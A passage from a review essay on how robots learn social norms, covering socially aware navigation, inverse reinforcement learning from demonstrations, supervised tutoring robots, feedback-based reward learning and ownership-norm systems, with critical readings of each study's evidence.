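3. It draws these paths on the camera image, and the model picks the most socially acceptable one.
4. It follows the current path closest to the model's choice, since people may have moved in the meantime, and uses a modified form of ORCA to avoid them. The robot takes more than half of the responsibility when a pedestrian is heading straight for it.

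The model is a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose a small model for speed and fine-tuned it on 4,851 images for which the much larger GPT-4o had chosen a path and given a reason. In *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) found that GPT-4o made 0.212 navigation decisions per second. Each decision took nearly five seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about six metres. Their own small model made 1.709 decisions per second.

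Fang and colleagues compared their system with five others in four staged settings, running three trials in each. They measured how long each robot spent in a "social zone", such as the space between two people talking. G-MPC, a planner that predicts how groups will move, entered the zone in every setting.

| Setting | Expected behaviour | Time in zone, G-MPC | Time in zone, Fang and colleagues |
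|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on a ladder wipes a glass wall | Keep well clear in case of a fall | 8.41 s | 0 s |
| Two people talk as they walk, and a third walks alone | Don't pass between the two | 2.63 s | 0 s |
| One person photographs another | Don't cross the line of sight | 3.67 s | 0 s |
| People queue at a vending machine | Don't cut in | 20.26 s | 0 s |

In the ladder and conversation settings, the new system also reached its goal faster than all the others, in about 28.5 seconds. It did not spend the least time facing pedestrians at close range in every setting, although Fang and colleagues say it did. With the walking group, it faced people for 1.80 seconds, compared with 1.66 for a system trained by reinforcement learning. However, that system never reached the goal within the 90-second limit, so its shorter facing time doesn't make it a better model of social behavior.

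The advantage seems to come largely from giving the model whole paths. When the researchers gave it only the first 1.2 metres of each path, it chose the same direction in 33 of 37 cases as VLM-Social-Nav, an older system that scores one movement at a time. VLM-Social-Nav had blocked a pedestrian in the conversation setting and got stuck near the queue. Predicting movement also helps. In a test on ten recorded scenes, 39% of the proposed paths cut through a group when the planner did not predict movement, compared with 9% when it predicted movement 2.4 seconds ahead.

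The division of labour also means that the model doesn't have to do the spatial calculations that Munje and colleagues found so difficult for such models. Models are unreliable when they choose a movement directly. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on 60 images, and even with their best prompt it matched the annotated action in only 63% of cases. Some of its other choices may have been acceptable, since there is often more than one polite way past a person. Fine-tuning small models improved their descriptions of the scene more than their choice of action. In Fang and colleagues' system, the model may still choose a path that annoys somebody, but it chooses only from paths that have already passed a collision check.

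The tests are stronger evidence that the robot can follow norms than that it can take part in a protocol. The people stood in assigned positions or walked in assigned directions, so they had little opportunity to step aside, hesitate or wave the robot through. The researchers defined the zones themselves to rely less on surveys, and they didn't ask people whether the robot had bothered them. The model also processes only the current image and has no memory of earlier ones, so the robot may join a queue in the middle if the queue extends beyond the edge of the image.

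### Standard signals for humanoid robots

If every manufacturer chose its own signals, a worker would have to learn a new protocol for each robot. The HRI4Humanoids working group wants to develop common terms and technical specifications for the social behaviour of humanoid robots. A handover can involve all seven categories listed in the group's call for experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*: distance, touch, gaze, pointing, body movement (including facial expressions), voice and timing.

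Humanoids need such agreement more than most robots because people will interpret their body language as they do each other's. The call includes a question about whether experts agree with the international standard ISO 8373, which defines a humanoid as a robot "with body, head, and limbs, looking and moving like a human". If a humanoid turns its head towards an outstretched hand, the worker will probably assume that it has seen the hand, even if its cameras are in its chest and point elsewhere. A standard could require the head to turn only towards things the robot has detected. Even with common signals, the robot and the worker would still need a shared rule for what happens during a handover when she doesn't take the screwdriver.

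## Learning norms from experience

A worker may leave a screwdriver in the robot's hand without explaining why, but the robot can still learn from what she does next and on other days. Many learning robots convert this experience into a reward function because it can also score actions nobody has demonstrated.

### From demonstrations to a reward function

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding the arm by hand. They keep the cup upright, low over the table, and away from people and an open laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this task to study how inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such demonstrations.

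The robot starts with a list of *features*, which are measurable properties that might matter, such as the distance to a laptop or the tilt of a cup. The reward for a movement is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to find the weights.

Teachers aren't perfectly consistent, so the usual model treats a demonstration as a noisy choice. The teacher could have made any of a huge number of movements and tends to pick better ones, though not every time. Merker and colleagues write the model as

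P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

- τ is a trajectory, meaning one complete movement from start to finish.
- P(τ) is the probability that the teacher demonstrates that trajectory.
- φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the trajectory, such as the distance to the laptop added up over all its points.
- θᵢ is the weight of feature i, or how much the teacher cares about it.
- βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that care.
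- Σ adds up the products for all the features, and exp is the exponential function.
- ∝ means "is proportional to". To get an actual probability, the robot divides by the total of the same expression over all possible trajectories, which it estimates from a sample.

For example, two trajectories might differ only in their distance from the laptop, with the wide one scoring 3 on that feature and the narrow one scoring 1. If θ and β are both 1, the teacher is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to take the wide route as the narrow one, and so takes it 88% of the time. If β is only 0.1, the teacher takes the wide route 55% of the time, despite caring about the laptop just as much.

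To learn, the robot looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If the teacher took the wide route in eight demonstrations out of ten, the best fit is βθ ≈ 0.69. Most methods use the same β for every feature, so its exact value matters little, because the trajectory the robot ranks highest depends only on the relative sizes of the weights.

Treating every inconsistency as noise can waste information. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) cites research suggesting that this oversimplifies how people teach, since they adapt to the learner's performance. For example, if the robot nearly hits the laptop after the second demonstration, the teacher may exaggerate the detour around it in the third.

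The learned weights also combine things that people distinguish. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, note that a reward function doesn't distinguish between rewarding an intention and rewarding an outcome. If a teacher tries to avoid the laptop but knocks it anyway, the robot records a collision. Comparing many people's behavior can help a robot tell the teacher's own preferences from the community's norms, but most home robots will have only a few teachers.

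### Norms that depend on the context

A fixed set of weights applies everywhere, even though a norm may hold in one room and not in the next. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of privacy, which matters when a domestic robot enters the bathroom but not the kitchen. Their method learns a separate reward function for each norm and an activation function that estimates each norm's current relevance. The robot then either adds up the reward functions, weighted by relevance, or follows the most relevant one.

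One test case is a simulated waiter on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. It has to get to the kitchen, but it should first serve the nearest guest who wants something and avoid disturbing the others. If the state includes whether each of five guests wants something, there are 32 combinations, and the number of states rises from 225 to 7,200. The running time of the main calculation grows with the square of that number, so it takes 1,024 times as long. With a separate reward function for each norm, the robot repeats the 225-state calculation once per norm, so ten norms take ten times as long.

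The saving depends on assuming that the context changes independently of what the robot does. This is odd for a waiter, since a guest who has just received a drink presumably no longer wants one. Many social norms raise the same difficulty; for example, a robot that joins a conversation changes who is talking to whom.

An activation function could help the care robot that Kasenberg and colleagues simulated. It would turn on the reward for giving care when the patient consents and turn it off if the patient refuses. A designer would still have to include the patient's latest signal in the context.

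Demonstrators may also follow different norms. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) developed a method called MORAL that combines varied demonstrations into one *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Many policies meet this condition, so the method keeps a probability distribution over the weight of each objective and adjusts the robot's behaviour to a person's preferences through interaction. They tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflict. MORAL can find a good compromise between a teacher who always stops to help and one who always delivers on time, but a person still has to express a preference between the two.

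### A tutor that learned under supervision

A robot can also learn from the results of its own actions, but when it learns this way around people, they are exposed to its mistakes. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to catch most of these mistakes before they affect anyone. In the method, SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies), the robot proposes actions and a teacher decides whether it carries them out.

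Researchers tested SPARC at two primary schools in Plymouth, UK. Children aged 8 to 10 sat at a large touchscreen opposite Nao, a small humanoid robot, and played a game about food webs. They had to keep ten animals alive by moving each one to something it could eat. Nao could congratulate or encourage the child, repeat the rules, draw attention to an item, or hint at a pairing by moving an animal towards its food. Hints about different items counted as different actions, so Nao had 655 actions to choose from. It based its choice on 210 numbers that described the situation, such as each animal's energy, the distances between items and the time since the child last touched something.

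The Nao robot started with no information about how to tutor. The teacher, a psychology PhD student with limited knowledge of machine learning, sat out of the children's view and chose the robot's actions on a tablet. She also marked the items each action concerned, and the program stored the action with only the inputs relevant to those items. When a similar situation arose, Nao suggested the stored action on her tablet. She could accept the suggestion, refuse it or choose something else, and if she did nothing, Nao carried it out after a short delay. The program stored accepted suggestions with a score of 1 and refused ones with −1. This method, called SPARC, therefore builds a policy directly from stored cases, without first working out a general reward function.

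The experiment involved 75 children in three groups of 25. One group played with Nao while the teacher supervised the robot. A second group then played with Nao acting alone, using what it had learned in just over three hours of teaching. The third group had a passive Nao that gave only the initial instructions.

The teacher had congratulated, encouraged and given hints at characteristic intervals after the child last fed an animal, and Nao's intervals matched hers for all five types of action that it used regularly. Nao also kept to her repertoire. For example, like her, it almost never moved an animal away from another to show that they didn't belong together.

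But Nao performed four of the five types of action at clearly different frequencies from hers, and the evidence on the fifth was inconclusive. Senft and colleagues think the learning method is probably responsible, because some stored cases resemble many situations and the program uses them much more than others. This is a shortcoming in social behaviour, since a tutor who congratulates at the right moments can still do it so often that the praise loses its meaning.

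The children found more correct pairings during the game with either active version of Nao than with the passive one, and the two active versions did about equally well. But the tests before and after the game showed no effect on learning. On average, children gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have worked as well as the learned policy, since they compared it only with a robot that did nothing.

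According to the logs, the teacher's workload did not fall as Nao improved, although the researchers had expected it to. The numbers of suggestions she accepted and refused, and of actions she started herself, stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last. In one published minute of her session with the 23rd child, she accepted only two of Nao's eight suggestions. She nevertheless reported that the work had become easier, and she had begun typing notes on a laptop while supervising.

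Her diary helps to explain the difference. Nao made suggestions so often that she couldn't always judge them in time. In an early session she wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions, and much later she still tended to refuse suggestions "even when they are valid". The program stored each refusal as evidence against the action, so when she refused a good suggestion out of caution or haste, she taught Nao something false. The study had only one teacher, and a less cautious one might have had a different experience.

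Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose starting even further from real people. In their "norm learning game", a program without a body receives a context, proposes a sequence of actions and gets feedback from human players. It starts with norms that researchers have collected through surveys. It moves on to virtual reality and then to a physical robot only after it does well enough. The game could be particularly useful for learning prohibitions. When the researchers asked people to list norms for places such as a library or a restaurant, people listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed less on the prohibitions. They may find it easier to object to a bad proposal than to think of everything a robot shouldn't do.

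### When people instruct and when they evaluate

SPARC's teacher could show Nao what to do or judge what it proposed, and most people seem to want both options. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting. At each point they could instruct it or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choices depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. Chi and Malle (2023) report in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's growing trust in the robot also influences the choice.

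In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022) found that people choose between instructive and evaluative feedback according to how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning. They built a single algorithm that learns from both. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by the same team, describes an early version.

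The robot has a policy that gives each action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. When the teacher instructs it, the robot adjusts its reward function to make the instructed action more probable in that state. When the teacher instead gives the robot's action a score f, the robot adjusts the reward function to reduce the quantity

−f · log π(a | s)

A positive score makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. A score of −2 has twice the effect of a score of −1. An instruction has the same form as a score of 1 but applies to the action the teacher named instead of the one the robot took, so one algorithm can handle both scores and instructions.

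Feedback changes the policy only through the reward function, and this helps the robot generalise. In Hsiung and colleagues' simulation, the robot moved around a 5 by 10 grid of coloured squares. It had to reach a square of one colour and avoid squares of certain others, which stood for prohibited rooms. It learned one reward for each of the five colours, so a scolding on one red square would lower its estimated reward for every red square.

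The teachers in this simulation were also programs, which let the researchers vary how they taught. One type of teacher scored the long-term prospects of the robot's current behaviour, but the robot treated each score as a rating of its latest action. With this teacher, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. A teacher that judged the latest action, with an extra penalty if it broke a norm, got much better results with robots that planned ahead.

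People could easily cause the same misunderstanding. Someone who has waited ten minutes for a robot to start clearing the table may say "good" when it finally sets off for the sink, even though it is carrying Casey's mug. The speaker is praising the robot's progress, but the robot may learn that it should take the mug.

Hsiung and colleagues also tried different mixtures of instruction and evaluation. More instruction tended to minimize violations, while more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal. They considered 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise, although the proportions made only a modest difference. The simulated teachers switched methods at random and always knew the best action. Real people choose more systematically, which Hsiung and colleagues think could make learning faster, but people also make mistakes. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple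 Feedback Types*, different types of feedback may complement each other or each introduce their own bias.

In the later work, Rosen and colleagues let simulated teachers comment on whole rooms instead of single steps. The robot learned faster and performed better with feedback about which rooms it may enter than with feedback about how to move through a particular room. Feedback about rooms is also closer to how people express norms, since they object to a robot being in the bedroom rather than to a single step it takes there. Scheutz and Little address the same problem by having their supermarket program, which labelled individual steps obligatory, also group sequences that recur across demonstrations into higher-level obligations.

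### When indifference and inattention look the same

Somebody who teaches a robot to carry coffee has to keep the cup level and watch out for people while guiding a heavy arm, so they may pass the laptop at a different distance each time even if they care about it. In the noisy-choice model, this teacher has a high θ for the laptop but a β close to zero. Another teacher might produce the same demonstrations because the laptop is old and they don't care about it, in which case their θ for it is close to zero.

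The robot can't tell these teachers apart because the formula contains β and θ only as a product. If either is zero, the feature drops out, and the demonstrations have the same probability whatever the value of the other. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help. A standard learner assumes that the teacher attends equally to everything, so it would conclude that the laptop doesn't matter and might later carry coffee right past it.

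The same ambiguity exists in a milder form when β isn't zero. For the teacher who took the wide route eight times out of ten, the product of the weight and β was about 0.69. A weight of 0.69 with a β of 1 fits this behavior as well as a weight of 6.9 with a β of 0.1, which would describe a teacher who cares ten times as much about the laptop but was less careful. Once β can differ between features, demonstrations alone don't even reveal which feature the teacher cares about most.

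If the laptop stood at the far edge of the table during every lesson, even an attentive teacher had no chance to show how to treat it. Merker and colleagues use a low β for this case as well.

### Asking for the missing demonstrations

In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method from Merker and colleagues, the robot works out which feature it may have misunderstood and asks about it. The method relies on people being more consistent about the things they attend to. The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. A spread that is normal for height above the table might be large for the tilt of a cup, so the robot then compares each feature's spread with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom cared about the feature and some of whom ignored it.

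The robot also can't tell from high variation in a feature whether the demonstrator wasn't paying attention to it or didn't care about it, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It might say, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". Merker and colleagues call this an explanation, but in the terms used here it is closer to a question, since it gives neither a rule nor a reason for a judgement.

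When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others. It does the opposite for the original demonstrations. In effect, it learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations, in which the teacher was concentrating on the laptop, and about everything else from the original ones.

A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more that addressed the robot's requests. The robot generally learned a better reward function than a robot that asked about random features, and did almost as well as a robot that the researchers had told which features were missing. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm, because trajectories that were good in other respects also tended to be low.

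The researchers then tested the requests on 12 people, who guided a real Franka robot arm as it moved a mug to the edge of a table. Participants did two tasks under each of three conditions. In one task the robot had misunderstood the distance to a person, and in the other it had misunderstood the distance to a laptop. Depending on the condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed how it would do the task before asking, or named the misunderstood feature. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, which the researchers added to a fixed initial set before the robot learned again.

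Performance improved only when the robot named the feature. The researchers scored the trajectories that each learned reward function would select, on a scale where 1 equals the full range between the worst and best available trajectories. The average score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot. The improvement is statistically significant, but it is about 2% of the range, so a user might not notice it.

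The comparison also changes two things at once: the robot's request and the weighting of the demonstrations. The researchers applied the special β values only when the robot had named the feature, because only then did they have reason to assume that participants had concentrated on it. Without these values, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the score by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. With the values applied in all three conditions, naming the feature still gave better results, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore supports combining the request with the weighting, but gives little evidence that the request would make people's demonstrations more informative for a robot that uses an ordinary learning method.

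The robot's request changed how people taught. Most participants reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong. After the robot named a feature, the demonstrations also varied more on the other features, which is consistent with people paying less attention to them. This gives a behavioral reason to weight those features less, though without the request the robot would have to guess which features its teacher had attended to.

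In the experiment, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. A deployed robot would have to identify the feature from its own measurements and would sometimes ask about the wrong one. It would then give a low weight to the information it needed.

Even a correct request can be ambiguous. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop to mean that they should keep the mug as far from it as possible. Others demonstrated a normal safe working distance, which brought the mug closer than before. Compared with unguided demonstrations, the spread between participants more than doubled in the laptop task and more than quadrupled in the task with a person. Each participant may have been consistent, but the method treats a wide spread as a sign of inattention, so a robot that pooled demonstrations from a whole office could conclude that nobody had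 paid attention to what it had asked about.

The study also did not test whether the robot can recognise when a person really doesn't care about something. The researchers told all participants to keep away from electronics and people, so everybody had a reason to care about both. A person who doesn't mind where the mug goes may still demonstrate something when a robot asks them to focus on the laptop, and the robot would then learn a norm that the person doesn't hold.

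To avoid pointless questions, Merker and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.2 to remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task. This worked for an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker in the simulation. However, they also prompted the model to leave out any feature whose relevance was unclear, and local norms are often unclear to outsiders. If an office has agreed that nobody carries drinks over one particular desk, a typical person wouldn't know this, and the filter could remove the question that would have revealed it.

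Five participants preferred the robot to name the feature in its requests, five preferred to watch it first, and two preferred no guidance. Several who liked to watch found it easier to correct a specific movement than to address an abstract uncertainty. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce participants' reported workload, since they still had to push the arm across the table.

Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. They also suggest letting people reply in words. A teacher could then settle the question by saying "keep drinks away from the laptop" or "that one's broken, ignore it". The robot could not have learned the second of these from any number of demonstrations.

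## Systems that learn norms from what people tell them

A remark such as "that one's broken, ignore it" is useful to a robot only if the robot has somewhere to store what the words mean. "Don't, that's Casey's!" needs three entries. Tan and colleagues gave their robot a separate store for each of the messages they find in the sentence. In a simplified version of their notation, the robot would record roughly this:

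| What the speaker conveys | Where the robot stores it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The mug belongs to Casey | Likely owners of each object | ownedBy(mug, Casey), with a probability |
| The robot must not pick up this mug | Permissions for single objects | forbid(pickUp, mug) |
| The reason is that it is Casey's | Norms | forbid pickUp if ownedBy Casey |

The permissions for single objects also allow exceptions. If a robot may handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil, the pencil needs its own entry.

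The robot gives ownership a probability because nobody tells it who owns everything in the room. If it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the norm "forbid trash if ownedBy any" applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold set by the user, and throws it away otherwise. The ownership probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, since two people can own something together. The robot may do anything that no entry forbids.

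### From single bans to rules

People often forbid an act without naming the rule behind it, so the robot also has to infer rules from cases. When someone forbids an act on some object, the robot starts with a rule that forbids that act on every object. It then narrows the rule with conditions, such as an owner, a colour or an area, trying to cover the new case while wrongly forbidding as few permitted cases as possible. When someone permits an act that a rule forbids, the robot adds an exception and tries to keep as many of the correct bans as it can. In one demonstration, people stopped the robot from picking up three objects that had owners and let it pick up one that had none. The robot inferred that it should not pick up anything with an owner, and refused when someone asked for another of Xuan's objects.

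Stated rules need different treatment because people leave things out. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it!" The robot therefore compares a stated rule with the permissions it already has and narrows the rule if they clash. Tan and colleagues don't have the robot widen rules because they reason, following the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, that people rarely give specifics when they mean something more general.

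Because of this caution, the robot in Casey's office may take Blake's mug the morning after it hears "that's Casey's", even though it will protect Casey's things. It would need more bans involving other people's mugs to infer the general rule. The robot can also narrow a rule only by using conditions in its vocabulary. Tan and colleagues leave time-dependent norms such as borrowing to future work, so their robot might narrow "my stuff" to "my red stuff" because colour happened to fit its examples.

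### From a ban to an owner

A robot that already has a rule about ownership can also reason backwards. Suppose it knows that it must not throw away anything with an owner. It tries to discard a mug, and someone says "no" without giving a reason. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely it is that the mug has an owner:

P(owned | ban) = P(ban | owned) × P(owned) / P(ban)

Suppose the robot starts with a 0.3 probability that the mug has an owner. If it does, the rule forbids discarding it, so P(ban | owned) is 1. There is also an independent 0.1 chance that some other rule forbids it, perhaps one about the shelf it came from. Discarding the mug is acceptable only if neither rule applies, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. P(ban) is therefore 0.37, and given a ban, the probability of an owner rises to 0.3 / 0.37, or about 0.81.

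If the chance that another rule applied were 0.5, the probability that the mug had an owner would rise only to 0.46. If another rule certainly applied, the probability would stay at 0.3, because the person would have said "no" either way. The calculation considers only rules the robot already has, so if someone said "no" because the bin was full, the robot would be 81% sure that the mug had an owner.

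A ban on an object that seems to have no owner is harder to interpret, because the robot may be wrong about the ownership or may lack a rule. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these possibilities, so they used a rule of thumb. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about the owner. Adding a reason to the ban, such as "That's Casey's," helps largely because it resolves this ambiguity.

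### How much the ownership robot learned

Tan and colleagues tested the robot's learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three agents owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away anything with an owner, don't pick up anything that belongs to agent 2, and don't collect anything red. It received permissions for some or all of the blocks, and either knew who owned them or was only 40% to 80% sure. The table gives the average accuracy of the rules it learned over 100 trials.

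| Share of permissions given | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.761 |

A robot that allowed everything would score only 0.583, because 15 of the 20 blocks have owners and it would be wrong about three-quarters of the throwing-away decisions. A robot that never threw anything away but allowed everything else would score about 0.75, nearly as much as the 0.761 in the hardest condition. The learned rules captured more of the bans on picking up and collecting than such a robot would, but with so few examples they often differed in meaning from the real norms.

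In a second test, the robot had to collect all the blocks or throw them all away, except where a norm forbade it. After each mistake, it was told whether the action was allowed and, where relevant, who owned the block. On average, it made 6.3 mistakes when collecting, compared with 8.75 for a robot that treated every action as allowed, and 6.3 when throwing away, compared with 15. The second comparison overstates the improvement, because a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, all of them wrong refusals.

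In all the trials behind these figures, the robot learned from example permissions, sometimes with the owner's name, and nobody stated a norm to it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well it learns from a sentence like the one about Casey's mug. The evidence for that is a video in which Baxter, a real robot, starts to throw away a red object while clearing a workspace. The user says "No Baxter, that's mine!", and Baxter records the owner, the ban and a norm. It then leaves the other red objects alone because it correctly predicts that they belong to the same person. The video shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how often it does.

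A later scene shows a weakness. After Baxter had refused to discard Xuan's object for Jake, Jake claimed that it was his alone. Baxter accepted the claim and threw the object away.

### Finding the owner with fewer questions

Newer systems concentrate on the owner, the first of the three entries. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) use the language model GPT-4o to estimate who owns each object in a simulated home. The model receives the residents' roles and occupations, a summary of who has used the object and how, and details of nearby and similar-looking objects. It gives each resident an ownership score between 0 and 1.

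The robot asks a question only when these scores leave it uncertain. It decides this using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from earlier cases in which the owner is known. Everyone who scores above the cut-off counts as a plausible owner, and the researchers set it so that this group should include the true owner at least 80% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.4 and a cup scores 0.6 for Mary, 0.5 for Tom and 0.1 for Bob, the robot asks whether the cup is Mary's or Tom's. The language model then interprets the reply, which can be in any words. For shared objects, the guarantee is weaker than the paper states, because the cut-off depends on the highest-scoring true owner and doesn't ensure that the group includes the others.

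The system identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects, which was better than assuming that each object belongs to whoever used it last. The robot could ask as many questions as there were objects, so part of its accuracy may come from the answers. The researchers also assigned the owners themselves and included objects that fit the residents' roles, such as a computer for the father who works in an office, which made the owners easier to identify. The test would have been harder if, for example, Mary had owned the computer.

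*COOL* (curiosity-driven object ownership learning) relies on watching people. According to *COOL* (2026), ownership remains uncertain when someone has borrowed an object or handled it only briefly, and the robot may then need a name label or an explicit answer. The real-world test involved a small number of people in one office. Even there, a colleague who uses Casey's mug every day while Casey is on leave would look like its owner to the robot.

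### Turning sentences into norm frames

Olson and Forbus's system converts a sentence into a *norm frame*, a record with slots for a behaviour, its context, its evaluation and its prevalence. From "You should not eat on the bus", it records eating as the behaviour, the bus as the context and impermissible as the evaluation. From "People rarely eat on the bus", it fills in the prevalence instead of the evaluation.

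A parser first proposes possible meanings for each word. Hand-written rules then search for an evaluation or a frequency, a behaviour and, optionally, a place. These rules also help to resolve ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", they look for a human action after "you can", so the system rejects the meaning of "run" that applies to water. "Should", "must" and plain imperatives produce "obligatory"; "can" and "may" produce "optional"; and negative forms produce "impermissible".

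The system stores its confidence as a Dempster-Shafer interval and gives every statement a weight of 0.9, whoever says it, so a single sentence is enough to pass its threshold for belief. Olson and Forbus describe a case in which a bus driver says you may eat on the bus, two friends say you should not, a stranger says you should, and a sign says you can. After all five statements, "optional" and "impermissible" each have an interval of about [0.47, 0.48]. These intervals are very narrow for such divided opinions because Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part of the evidence, which here is 99.8% of the total.

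In tests, the system found a norm in all 100 sentences that expressed one and in 4 of the 135 that didn't. This gives an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed norms and no false alarms. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, 47 on how people judge a behaviour and 47 on how often it occurs.

The questions closely followed the training sentences. After "People often cry at funerals", for example, the system had to say how often someone cries at funerals. The perfect score therefore shows that it stored and combined the statements correctly, which is much easier than understanding them. One answer counted as correct was that walking in the hallway is obligatory, which the system had learned from "Walk in the hallway". A child would understand this instruction as a ban on running, but a robot that took the answer literally would treat stopping there as a violation.

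This system would have difficulty with "Don't, that's Casey's!" because the sentence names neither a behaviour nor a place, and the frame has no slot for a reason. Olson and Forbus also acknowledge that their system cannot criticise what it is taught, so it would learn outdated rules about what women should do as readily as rules about eating in the bathroom.

### Rewards from ordinary remarks

People sometimes teach a robot with remarks like "good job" or "you should have gone to the living room" instead of stating rules. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to turn such remarks into a reward function.

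They first recorded how people teach each other. In an online game, a learner steered a cartoon robot around a screen and had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. Some shapes earned points and others lost them, but only the teacher could see which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner any messages they liked. The 104 pairs produced three types of feedback:

- *Evaluative* feedback, such as "Not a good move", appeared in 63% of rounds.
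- *Descriptive* feedback concerns a property of the objects, as in "I think Yellow is bad". It appeared in 34%.
- *Imperative* feedback names something the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better". It appeared in 6%.

Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved.

The researchers' program extracts two things from a remark: a number for how positive or negative it is, and the features it concerns. It then looks for reward weights that would explain the number. Suppose the learner has collected three pink circles and one blue square, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which the program scores as +17. The program adjusts its weights to bring

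0.75 × (weight of pink circles) + 0.25 × (weight of blue squares)

closer to 17. Many pairs of weights would do, so the praise leaves open which shapes earned it. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and applies directly to yellow.

Sumers and colleagues also built a "pragmatic" version, which assumes that a feature is probably good if a teacher mentions it in a neutral tone, as in "pink circles", and probably not worth pursuing if the teacher leaves it out. A third version used a small neural network trained on the recorded games. In a new experiment, 148 people each taught one of the three programs. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score.

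| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program did nearly as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. In a separate test on the recorded messages, it scored 58.2 when it learned only from descriptions and 50.4 when it learned only from evaluations. This supports the idea that learners gain more from general descriptions than from evaluations, at least in a game where only a few colours and shapes matter.

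The assumptions that helped in the game could mislead a robot in an office. The program splits messages at commas, so it would process "Don't, that's Casey's!" as two remarks. The second is neutral in tone, and the pragmatic version would probably take it as a recommendation. The neural network had a related problem with negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Many social norms are prohibitions, so a robot would hear far more negative descriptions than these teachers gave.

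### Explanations as corrections to a language model

A language model has already learned some good manners from its training, so a robot could use people's explanations to correct the model instead of starting from scratch. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach.

The data come from two collections of simulated living-room scenes. MannersDB has 750 scenes with a Pepper robot. People rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be for the robot to do each of eight things, such as vacuuming or carrying warm food, and explained their ratings. MannersDB+ has 3,000 scenes with three types of robot and nine actions. Doğan and colleagues seem to give its number of annotations, 9,238, as the number of people who annotated it. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, report 9,238 annotations from 444 people, which fits the average of about three per scene.

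GRACE works in three steps:

1. A classifier predicts whether people would agree about the scene.
2. A language model receives a written description of the scene and scores each action. If the classifier expects agreement, the robot uses these scores.
3. If it expects disagreement, a neural network adjusts the scores with the help of a person's explanation.

Before the explanation reaches the network, another language model replaces the text with labels in seven categories: whether people are busy, whether the situation is safe, which way the robot faces, how much space it has, whether it is capable of the task, how close it is to people, and how crowded the room is. Each category has two opposite values and a neutral one. "There is a child next to the robot" might become "close" and "dangerous", with the rest neutral. A person checked 200 coded explanations and agreed with about 95% of the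 labels. The scheme has no category for ownership, so "that's Casey's" would be labeled neutral in all seven.

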